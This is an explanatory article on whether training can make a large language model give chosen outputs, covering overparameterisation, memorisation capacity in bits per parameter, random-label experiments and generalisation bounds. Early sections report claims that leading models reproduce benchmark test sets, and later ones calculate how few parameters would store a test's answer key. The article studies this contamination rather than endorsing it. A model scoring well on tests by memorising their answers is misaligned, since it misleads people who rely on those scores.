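# Can training make a large model produce any chosen output? Capacity, the bias-variance trade-off and evaluation results

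## The question and when a model counts as overparameterised

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The result depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs come close to the ones the developers want. Most current models have billions of them. With so many parameters to adjust, it is natural to ask how far training can push a model towards outputs chosen in advance, and what happens to the rest of its behaviour in the process. Statisticians were asking much the same about curves and small datasets long before chatbots existed.

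Some people argue that training can make a model with billions of parameters say anything, so its answers and test scores prove nothing. This argument often comes up when chatbots claim to be conscious. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, the director of a centre for the study of human and machine intelligence argues that such claims are no evidence either way, since a model built from human writing will mirror what people write about their inner lives. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (2023) proposes learning about models' internal states from their own statements, but starts from the premise that those statements are currently spurious. Anthropic writes in its guidelines for its Claude models that it inevitably shapes Claude's self-perception and has a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it brings out.

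The worry about test scores is that developers take training text from web pages that also contain the test questions and answers. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* discusses this problem. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* reports that analysts have evidence that several leading models reproduce popular test sets word for word.

The other side starts from a warning in statistics textbooks that a model with enough parameters to match its training examples exactly will also match the errors and accidents in them, and will then do badly on anything new. Statisticians call this overfitting. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post, gives the standard illustration, in which a little noise is added to points on a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points and a cubic predicts well, but a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every noisy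 point predicts very badly. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) describes the general form of this idea, the bias-variance trade-off, as a dominant dogma in machine learning. If this is right, a network with billions of parameters should already do badly on new data, and forcing it to give chosen answers should ruin its performance.

Both arguments treat two questions as one: whether training can make a model give chosen outputs for the training prompts, and what the model will then output for other prompts. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to answer "No" when users ask whether it is conscious, and trains it on a thousand phrasings of the question, each paired with "No". Training can almost certainly make the model output "No" for all thousand, because a large model can store far more than a thousand short answers. But users will also ask the question in Hungarian or halfway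 through a story about robots, and they will ask about unrelated things such as their taxes. Fitting the list perfectly doesn't determine what the model outputs for these other prompts. That depends on the examples, the training method and what the model had learned before, and experiments have had mixed results.

Each side is partly right once we separate fitting a finite list of outputs from behaving as intended everywhere else. The sceptic is right that developers can train a model to give a chosen answer, but it doesn't follow that they trained in this one, or that a model which gets a new problem right was merely repeating something. In the textbook warning, the high-degree polynomial passes through every point and fails between them. So even if the warning always held, developers could still fit chosen outputs, though the model would do worse on other inputs.

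### Fitting and generalising

The vocabulary for this question comes from statistics. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two *parameters*, a and b, and changing them changes the output y for a given input x. Meta's language model Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which play the same role.

To train a model, developers give it an input together with a *target output*, the answer that training pushes the model to give. For the input "The capital of Australia is", the target might be "Canberra", but developers could also use "Sydney", because training works the same way whether or not the target is true. The *loss* measures how far the model is from the target. For language models, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If "Canberra" gets a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gets one in a thousand, the loss is about 10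 bits. Training calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions, and then moves on to the next examples.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, set out the gap between what training does and what people want from it. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, training looks for a function h that makes the average loss on those examples small:

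training error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. What people want is a small *test error*, the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) for a fresh example from the same source. A model that gets 990 of its 1,000 training questions right and 800 of 1,000 new ones has a training error of 1% and a test error of about 20%. *Generalisation* is good performance on the new ones, as when a model that practised addition gets 347 + 518 right without having met that sum. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, so that the training error is zero, as the high-degree polynomial does.

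Because test error is measured on new examples from the same source as the training data, the developer of the chatbot can use it to estimate how often the model would answer "No" to further phrasings of the kind already on the list. It does not measure how the model would respond to Hungarian or to robot stories if the list had none. A low test error is therefore not enough to show that the model is "behaving as intended on all other inputs", and much confusion about language models comes from treating the two as the same.

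### From pretraining to evaluation

Developers train a language model in stages that use very different amounts of data. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. For example, training might raise the probability of "mat" after "The cat sat on the".

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then continues the training on example answers that the model should reproduce. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Microsoft's developers made such examples for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. They generated several responses to each curated user prompt and kept the best, as judged by another language model. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, without a fixed answer to copy. The model might make sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem, and training makes the attempts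 that reached the right result more probable. RL gives less control over the output than SFT, because it can only reward an answer that the model produces at least occasionally.

Fine-tuning does not have to change all of a model's parameters. Developers can instead freeze the original model and train a small set of new weights, called an *adapter*. LoRA, a common type of adapter, adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a large one. A large table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds almost 17 million numbers, while thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold about 65,000 in total.

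An *evaluation* is a test of the finished model, usually a fixed set of questions with a score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model's parameters don't change during an evaluation, so a model can fit a test only if the test's questions, or very similar ones, are used in training.

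### Parameters against data

Whether a neural network is overparameterised depends on the dataset, although people often use the term as if it described the network alone. A model is overparameterised for a dataset when it has more adjustable capacity than it needs to fit that dataset exactly. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses the simplest version of this comparison, in which a model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than there are training examples.

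Belkin and colleagues refine the count. To fit its training data exactly, a model that produces several numbers for each example needs about as many parameters as examples multiplied by outputs. They tried this with a simple network that sorted images of handwritten digits into ten classes. With 4,000 images, exact fitting began at about 40,000 parameters, which in their design means a hidden layer of about fifty units. By the same arithmetic, ImageNet, a collection of roughly a million photographs in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, and many networks used on it at the time were smaller than that. The same networks are overparameterised when trained on a much smaller collection.

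Language models show the same reversal on a larger scale. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives pretraining totals of 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 3 7B and 15 trillion for the similar-sized Llama 3 8B. The Llama total is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The table compares Llama's pretraining with later uses of a model of the same size. The fine-tuning and test sizes are round numbers for illustration: 10,000 example answers of 200 tokens each, an adapter of 20 million weights, and a test of 500 questions.

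| Use of an 8-billion-parameter model | Adjustable parameters | Items to fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | about 1,900 tokens per parameter |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 8 billion | 2 million tokens | 4,000 parameters per token |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 20 million | 2 million tokens | 10 parameters per token |
| Fitting the answers to a test | 8 billion | 500 answers | 16 million parameters per answer |

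The ratio of weights to training tokens is more than seven million times higher in full fine-tuning than in pretraining. Even the adapter, which has 0.25 per cent as many weights as the model, has more weights than the fine-tuning set has tokens. The test is smaller than the fine-tuning set. If each question offers four options, the whole answer key comes to 1,000 bits.

Raw counts are a crude measure, since parameters differ in how much they can hold and some text is easier to predict than other text. For pretraining, though, the margin is so wide that this hardly matters. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a storage limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter on models much smaller than Llama 3 8B. If that limit carries over, Llama 3 8B has room for about 0.002 bits per token of its training text, which is too little to store the text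 word for word.

In 2019, language models were commonly trained with about as many parameters as the dataset had tokens, according to *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019). GPT-3 and Gopher, flagship models of the next two years, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) changed this practice. It concluded from over 400 trained models that model size and training data should grow in proportion as the compute budget increases. Its test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of computation and four times the data. This work led to the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

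The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate; *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12 on its own data. The ratio gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation, and does not mark the point at which a model stops being overparameterised. Developers now routinely train on far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once it has many users. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratios for 257 models whose developers had published both parameter and token counts. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those of 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion.

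Researchers can produce exceptions on purpose by withholding data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, to imitate a future with plentiful computing power but little fresh text. With the usual training settings, too many passes over the text made the loss on unseen text rise again, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters, seven for each token, did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models kept improving only when the researchers penalised large weights up to about thirty times more heavily than is standard. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, made four passes over their data and saw no overfitting, even with as few as 12.5 different tokens per parameter, so repetition alone does not cause overfitting, at least up to four passes.

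An average over all of pretraining can also mislead because some passages recur far more often than others. A licence text, a famous speech or a widely copied test question may occur on thousands of web pages. A model that trains on the same words that many times can learn to reproduce them exactly, even though it fits most of its data only loosely. Results about interpolation apply directly to fine-tuning sets and to the answers of a test, because parameters far outnumber the items to fit. Applying them to pretraining takes more care, since they cover passages that recur often enough, or a corpus as small as the one Kim and colleagues used, but not the 15 trillion tokens as a whole.

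## How many arbitrary answers a network can store

A large model has far more parameters than a fine-tuning set or an answer key has items. This makes an exact fit plausible, but it doesn't prove that suitable parameter values exist. Lists of answers without any pattern, such as the results of coin tosses, are the hardest to fit because nothing the network stores about one item helps with the next. A network that can fit every such list can fit any list a trainer chooses.

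### One hinge for each answer

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can output any n chosen numbers for any n different inputs. Here d is the count of numbers that describe each input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The network has n units of a common type, the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which works like a hinge: its output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. The network multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds up the results:

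c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + w₂ max(a·x − b₂, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0)

The projection a consists of d numbers. With n thresholds b and n weights w, that makes 2n + d.

We can choose a so that a·x is a different number for every input, then place one threshold just below each of these numbers, so that each unit stays off for all the inputs below its own. The weights can then be found one at a time, starting from the input with the smallest a·x. Only one unit is on there, so w₁ alone sets the output. At the next input two units are on, and since w₁ is already fixed, w₂ makes up the remaining difference. This is a triangular system of equations, and it has exactly one solution whatever the targets are.

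Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the trainer wants the outputs 1, 0 and 1:

- At x = 1, 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- At x = 2, 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- At x = 3, 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

Changing only w₃, to 8, makes the network output 0 for the last input instead. The method doesn't control the outputs for inputs outside the training set. With the original weights, the network outputs 2 at x = 1.5, −2 at x = 2.5 and 7 at x = 4, although every target was 0 or 1.

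Zhang and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They cropped each to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers. By the theorem, 102,352 weights are enough to give each photograph any chosen class number. The networks they trained on these photographs had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The theorem establishes only that fitting weights exist, and their experiments with random labels test whether training finds them.

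### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

The construction uses two weights for each answer but doesn't limit how many digits each weight has. If two inputs are very close together on the line, the weights become very large. Dividing all the inputs and thresholds in the example by 1,000, for instance, multiplies the weights by 1,000. A number with many digits can hold a lot of information, and later proofs use this, so the number of parameters alone doesn't set the limit on how many answers a network can store.

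Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that about √n parameters are enough to store n answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is very deep but only twelve units wide. It places the inputs on a line, as before, and divides them into about √n groups of about √n neighbours. For each group it stores two very long whole numbers. One contains the positions of the group's inputs, written one after another, and the other contains their answers in the same order. The early layers select the two numbers for an input's group. The later layers then extract the positions one by one, compare each with the input and, on a match, output the answer from the same place in the other number.

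A million yes-or-no answers would make roughly 1,000 groups of 1,000, so the number encoding each group's answers would be about 1,000 binary digits long. Computers usually store a network's weights in 16 or 32 bits, which rules this out in practice. Vardi and colleagues also proved, mainly by counting, that a cleverer design can't avoid the need for so many bits. A network with P parameters of B bits each has at most 2 to the power PB different settings, ignoring the choice of which units to connect. There are 2 to the power n possible lists of n yes-or-no answers, and each needs its own setting, so P times B has to be at least about n. A trainer can use fewer parameters with more bits each, or the reverse, but the total number of bits can't fall much below the number of answers.

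The square-root result also requires the inputs to be a minimum distance apart. If they can be arbitrarily close, some sets of n inputs need about n/2 parameters, according to a 1997 theorem that Vardi and colleagues cite.

Language models use a different architecture, the *transformer*, which alternates *attention* layers, which combine information from different tokens, with *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) extends the square-root result to this architecture. About √N parameters are enough to give a chosen answer after each of N token sequences, and the length of the sequences makes almost no difference. A single attention layer that only takes an average is enough to tell the sequences apart. The weights again take about √N bits each, for a total of about N bits.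 If the transformer has to output a chosen answer at every one of the n tokens in each sequence, the number of parameters rises to about √(nN).

These proofs construct the weights mathematically. Vardi and colleagues left open whether standard training can find similar weights, so researchers have to measure how much trained networks can store.

### Measuring capacity with random data

A good measurement of how much a model can store needs data that the model can predict only by storing it. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so skill at language or arithmetic doesn't help a model predict them. Identifying each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string contains exactly 704 bits of information.

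To find out how much of this a trained model has stored, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with the model's help. The cost of each token is simply the model's loss on it, in bits. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly pays the full 11 bits per token. If training has raised the probability of the correct token to one half, the cost falls to 1 bit and the model must contain 10 bits about that token. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of V:

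memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − (total cost under the trained model)

Partial knowledge counts too, so a model that has narrowed a token down to two equally likely candidates gets credit for 10 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of different sizes. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at a value proportional to the number of parameters, which gives the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because a better training method might find weights that store more.

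Other researchers have counted stored bits with different material:

- Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together come to about 47 bits per person. The same facts appeared in many different wordings, and the count covers only the facts.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each item. They searched for the smallest transformer that recalled every fact in a dataset without error.
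- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, gave very small transformers four random tokens and one random label to store for each input.
- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, took over the random strings of Morris and colleagues but trained adapters on top of frozen models.

| Measurement | Material | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | random strings | 3.51 |
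| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | random strings | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, full fine-tuning of a small model | random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the same model | random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | random facts, perfect recall | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | biographies | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | biographies | about 1 |
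| Song and Ye | one random label per input | 0.785 |

### Why the figures differ

No experiment has separated all the causes, but some of the gap must come from what each study counts. Morris and colleagues give credit for every token, including partly remembered ones. Basareh and colleagues accept a model only if it recalls every fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li give no credit for anything the model retains about wording. However, the knowledge they do count is usable, since the model can answer a question such as when a given person was born, rather than only continue a familiar sentence.

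Training time matters at least as much. Allen-Zhu and Li measured half the capacity when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. Tan and colleagues measured 14 to 34 per cent less capacity after 16,000 steps than after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly. Basareh and colleagues showed each fact up to 40,000 times. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, as earlier researchers had done, the models needed far more parameters to store the same large datasets.

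Song and Ye's low figure probably reflects how they trained their models, which had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They wanted to study how models come to generalise, so they used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make it harder for a network to store arbitrary details. They also counted only a single label for each input, although the network had to recognise the whole input to produce it, and they subtracted bits wherever a model confidently predicted the wrong label. They don't present their result, which comes from one training recipe, as a ceiling for the architecture.

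Storing each weight in more bits adds little capacity. Morris and colleagues gained only 9 per cent by going from 16 to 32 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models to 8 bits and lost no capacity, although at 4 bits it dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter. Trained networks therefore use only a small part of the space in each weight and pack information far less densely than the networks in the proofs. They also gain less from depth. Basareh and colleagues held the width of their transformers at 8 and added up to 16 layers, and the number of facts the models could store grew more slowly than the number of layers. They gave every depth the same training budget, though, so longer training might narrow the gap.

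In one of their results, the width that a transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could store many times more. This seems to conflict with a fixed number of bits per parameter, but the *embedding table* explains the result. The table holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. More facts meant more people and places, and each new one added a row. For the largest dataset, 49,920 facts, the layers of the network had just 4,617 parameters, while the table contained 99 per cent of the total. Counting the table, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter.

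Basareh and colleagues also varied the vocabulary size while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 entities and one relation, while 96 entities and 96 relations required a width of 45. These networks have roughly 56,000 and 34,000 parameters according to the paper's formulas, which works out to 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter. The first network stored 7.5 times as many facts per unit of width as the second, but only about 1.2 times as many bits per parameter.

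A network needs less capacity to store facts that follow a pattern. In one type of dataset, every relation worked both ways, so if A was a sibling of B, B was a sibling of A. With 360 or more facts, the transformers needed less width to store these datasets than to store unrelated facts. The capacity figures therefore describe the worst case, in which the trainer's chosen answers follow no rule.

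All these models are much smaller than the ones people use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers indirect evidence about larger ones. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions, some extremely obscure, on the assumption that a model can't work out facts such as the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones answered no more questions correctly for their size than older ones, within the precision of the test. These results give no sign that developers have found a way to store more facts per parameter, though the test doesn't measure bits per parameter.

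### How much an adapter holds

Many developers fine-tune models with adapters, which might have been too small or too constrained to store arbitrary answers. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored somewhat less per trained parameter than full fine-tuning did. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a LoRA adapter with tables 16 columns wide stored 3.40 bits per trained parameter, 86 per cent of the figure for full fine-tuning. With tables one column wide, it stored 2.39 bits.

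With the same number of trained weights, adapters on the MLP layers stored about 3.1 bits per parameter and adapters on the attention layers about 2.0. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal state at the current token, whereas an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens.

They also tried Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. An adapter with 550,000 weights on the half-billion-parameter version stored 98 per cent of the information in 800 random strings and 93 per cent of that in 1,600. An adapter about twice as large on a bigger version stored 98 per cent of the information in 1,600 strings and 94 per cent of that in 3,200. The strings are pure noise, and pretraining had, if anything, made them harder to store. Before fine-tuning, encoding an average string with the smaller Qwen model took 1,068 bits, 364 more than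 random guessing would, because pretraining had fitted the model to ordinary text. The adapter had to eliminate that excess before any of its storage counted.

### A storage budget for a test

We can use these figures to calculate how many parameters a model needs to store the answers to a test. Each answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, so its answer key is 396 bits. The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions, so its key is 28,084 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the GPQA Diamond key needs 110 parameters and the MMLU key about 7,800. Even at Song and Ye's lower figure of 0.785 bits, the MMLU key needs only about 36,000 parameters, or one in every 220,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

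A model also has to identify each question, and the key alone doesn't include the information needed to do that. Song and Ye's networks also had to tell their inputs apart, so their figure already includes some of the capacity this takes. It should be easier for a pretrained model, which already represents differently worded questions differently.

Storing the questions and solutions word for word takes more space, but still very little. The test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions, has 5,000 problems. If each problem and its solution total 300 tokens, and the model has to store 5 bits per token, the full text takes 7.5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is about two million parameters, or less than 0.03 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model. An adapter with 20 million weights could hold the text several times over at 2 bits per weight.

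Training a chatbot to answer "No" to 1,000 phrasings of one question takes little capacity. Even if a coin toss decided each answer, the list would contain 1,000 bits, which would take fewer than 300 parameters to store at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. Since all the answers are "No", the model can use one rule for the whole list instead of storing each answer.

At the other extreme are pretraining data. A model with 8 billion parameters cannot store 15 trillion tokens word for word, whether or not the measured figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is right. At 16 bits each, its weights contain only 128 billion bits. Even if general knowledge of language left only one bit per token to store, the model would need 15 trillion bits, more than 100 times as many.

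How much a model stores about a fact depends on how often the fact appears in training and on what else is in the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much about those facts as models trained without the useless text. With 1,000 appearances, the shortfall shrank to a factor of 1.3. Adding a special marker to the front of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, cut the shortfall at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A test that appears once in a vast pretraining corpus is therefore much less likely to be stored than one that a developer trains on repeatedly, even though the model has ample room for both.

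### What no amount of training can fit

Some lists of targets are impossible to fit, however long the training lasts. The simplest example requires two different answers to the same input. If a training set pairs "Are you conscious?" equally often with "Yes" and with "No", a language model can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, and its average loss can't fall below 1 bit per example. The developer can remove the conflict by putting different instructions before the question in the two cases, so that the inputs are no longer identical.

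A network can't store different answers for inputs that it can't distinguish. Kajitsuka and Sato therefore had to assume that two sequences have the same answer if they contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. The transformer in their proof has no information about word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man today" from "man bites dog today". Language models normally avoid this problem by adding information about each token's position.

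A list can also contain more information than the trained parameters can hold. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, models given too many strings still stored roughly as many bits as they had room for. Tan and colleagues sometimes saw a worse outcome. Their small Qwen adapter stored 54 per cent of the information in 3,200 strings, but with 6,400 strings it finished training with no measurable storage and predicted none of the strings better than blind guessing would.

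Finally, a network can't produce an output that its last layer can't express. A classifier with ten output classes can't output an eleventh, and subtler versions of this limit can be mistaken for a lack of storage. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained model and to a copy with random weights. The adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained model but 0.71 on the random copy, which made it look as if memorising depended on knowledge from pretraining.

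The actual cause was that the random copy's output scores were too small. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In the random copy, the highest possible score was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. This gave the highest-scoring token a probability of only about 2 per cent, so more than 5 of a token's 11 bits would remain unstored even if the adapter had memorised it perfectly. Tan and colleagues then added one trainable parameter that multiplied all the scores. With this change, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random copy, compared with 2.96 on the pretrained model.

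## What training does when the labels are random

A network with enough capacity can store any list of answers, but training might not find the weights that do so. The usual method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), starts from random weights and adjusts them using a few examples at a time, so it could get stuck before it fits a list with no pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ordinary image classifiers, and their results ruled out several standard explanations of why networks generalise.

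### Labels assigned by chance

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" replaced every label in the training sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with one drawn at random. A photograph of a frog might be labelled "lorry" throughout training. The networks, the learning rate and all other settings were the same as for the true labels. The table gives the results without regularisation, which means measures that discourage overfitting.

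| Network and dataset | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
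| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the networks fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones, but their test accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet the network learned about 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes, and Zhang and colleagues thought that some tuning would probably have brought its training accuracy to 100 per cent.

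Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss stayed high at first because the corrections for different photographs had nothing in common. After several passes over the data, it began to fall quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the labels and altered the photographs instead. In one version they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, in another they rearranged each image's pixels differently, and in a third they replaced the images with random noise. The networks fitted all three training sets too. They began to fit the noise images sooner than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of frogs do.

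When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing. The networks were therefore learning from the correct labels while they memorised the wrong ones.

Regularisation did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, the ImageNet network still learned 87.8 per cent of them, and with both weight decay and dropout it learned 91.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet failed to. None of the reported random-label runs used data augmentation, which crops or recolours the photographs differently on each pass. Augmentation would probably have made the task harder, because the network would have had to learn the same arbitrary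 label for many versions of each photograph.

Regularisation was not the main reason for good test results on the true labels either. Removing weight decay and data augmentation lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent, but random guessing would have scored 0.1 per cent.

### Why the classical guarantees become empty

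Before these experiments, researchers usually explained good test results by showing that a model was too limited to fit its training data by luck. If a model can produce only a few patterns of answers, and one of them matches thousands of examples, that pattern will probably match new examples too. Statisticians have two standard measures of how limited a class of models is.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, applies to classes of models that give yes-or-no answers. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible list of answers. For example, models that answer "yes" whenever a number exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single input, but no threshold gives "yes" to 1 and "no" to 2. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of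 3.

Classical theory limits the gap between training and test error to roughly the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of training examples. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, the gap is around one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The hinge network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs, so its VC dimension is at least n. With n training examples, the ratio is therefore at least 1, and the theory allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

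*Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class fits coin tosses on the actual training inputs. Each of the m inputs xᵢ gets a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and we look for the model h in the class that agrees with these labels best:

Rademacher complexity = average over σ of [ max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

A model that matches 55 per cent of the coin tosses and misses 45 per cent scores 0.10, and a perfect match scores 1. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting guarantee for yes-or-no classifiers, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

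test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.02. If the best models in the class match only 55 per cent of coin tosses, test error can exceed training error by at most about 12 percentage points. If the class can match every list of coin tosses, the complexity is 1, and the formula limits test error to 102 per cent. Every classifier's test error is below that limit, so the guarantee is empty, or *vacuous*.

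Zhang and colleagues tested only some of the possible lists of labels, but networks that fit 50,000 random choices among ten classes can presumably fit coin tosses as well. The same Inception network, trained in the same way, had a test error of 14 per cent with true labels and 90 per cent with random ones. Any guaranteed upper limit on test error that depends only on the network and the training method must hold in both cases, so it can't be below 90 per cent. This also rules out explanations based on *uniform stability*, a measure of how much the trained model can change when one training example is replaced, because that measure doesn't depend on the labels.

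Becker and colleagues later used random labels to measure memorisation during normal training. They trained an image transformer on ImageNet with the true labels and added an extra layer to predict a random label for each photograph from the network's internal features. They trained only this layer on the random labels, yet it got about 70 per cent of them right. It failed when it used the features of an untrained network. Ordinary training had made individual photographs easier to tell apart, even though the task was to group them into classes.

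The network was then penalised whenever the extra layer succeeded. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, so reducing memorisation doesn't always improve generalisation.

### Guarantees based on compression

A guarantee can avoid this problem if it depends on the particular model that training found. One way is to measure how far that model can be compressed. There are at most 2 to the power C models with a description of C bits, so if C is small compared with the number of examples, it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. This approach belongs to a family of results called *PAC-Bayes* bounds. For an error between 0 and 1, and a method of compression chosen before seeing the data, the guarantee is:

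test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Suppose that a network trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10 can be compressed to 5,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its test error is at most 19 percentage points above its training error. A network that has fitted random labels can't be compressed nearly as far, because it contains 50,000 arbitrary choices among ten classes, or about 166,000 bits. With that value of C, the bound on the gap exceeds 100 percentage points. The formula can therefore give a useful guarantee for the first network but not the second, even if they have the same architecture.

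Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous generalization guarantees for language models, meaning guarantees that a model does better than guessing every token at random. They treated each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. This left so few examples that they had to compress the models severely, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

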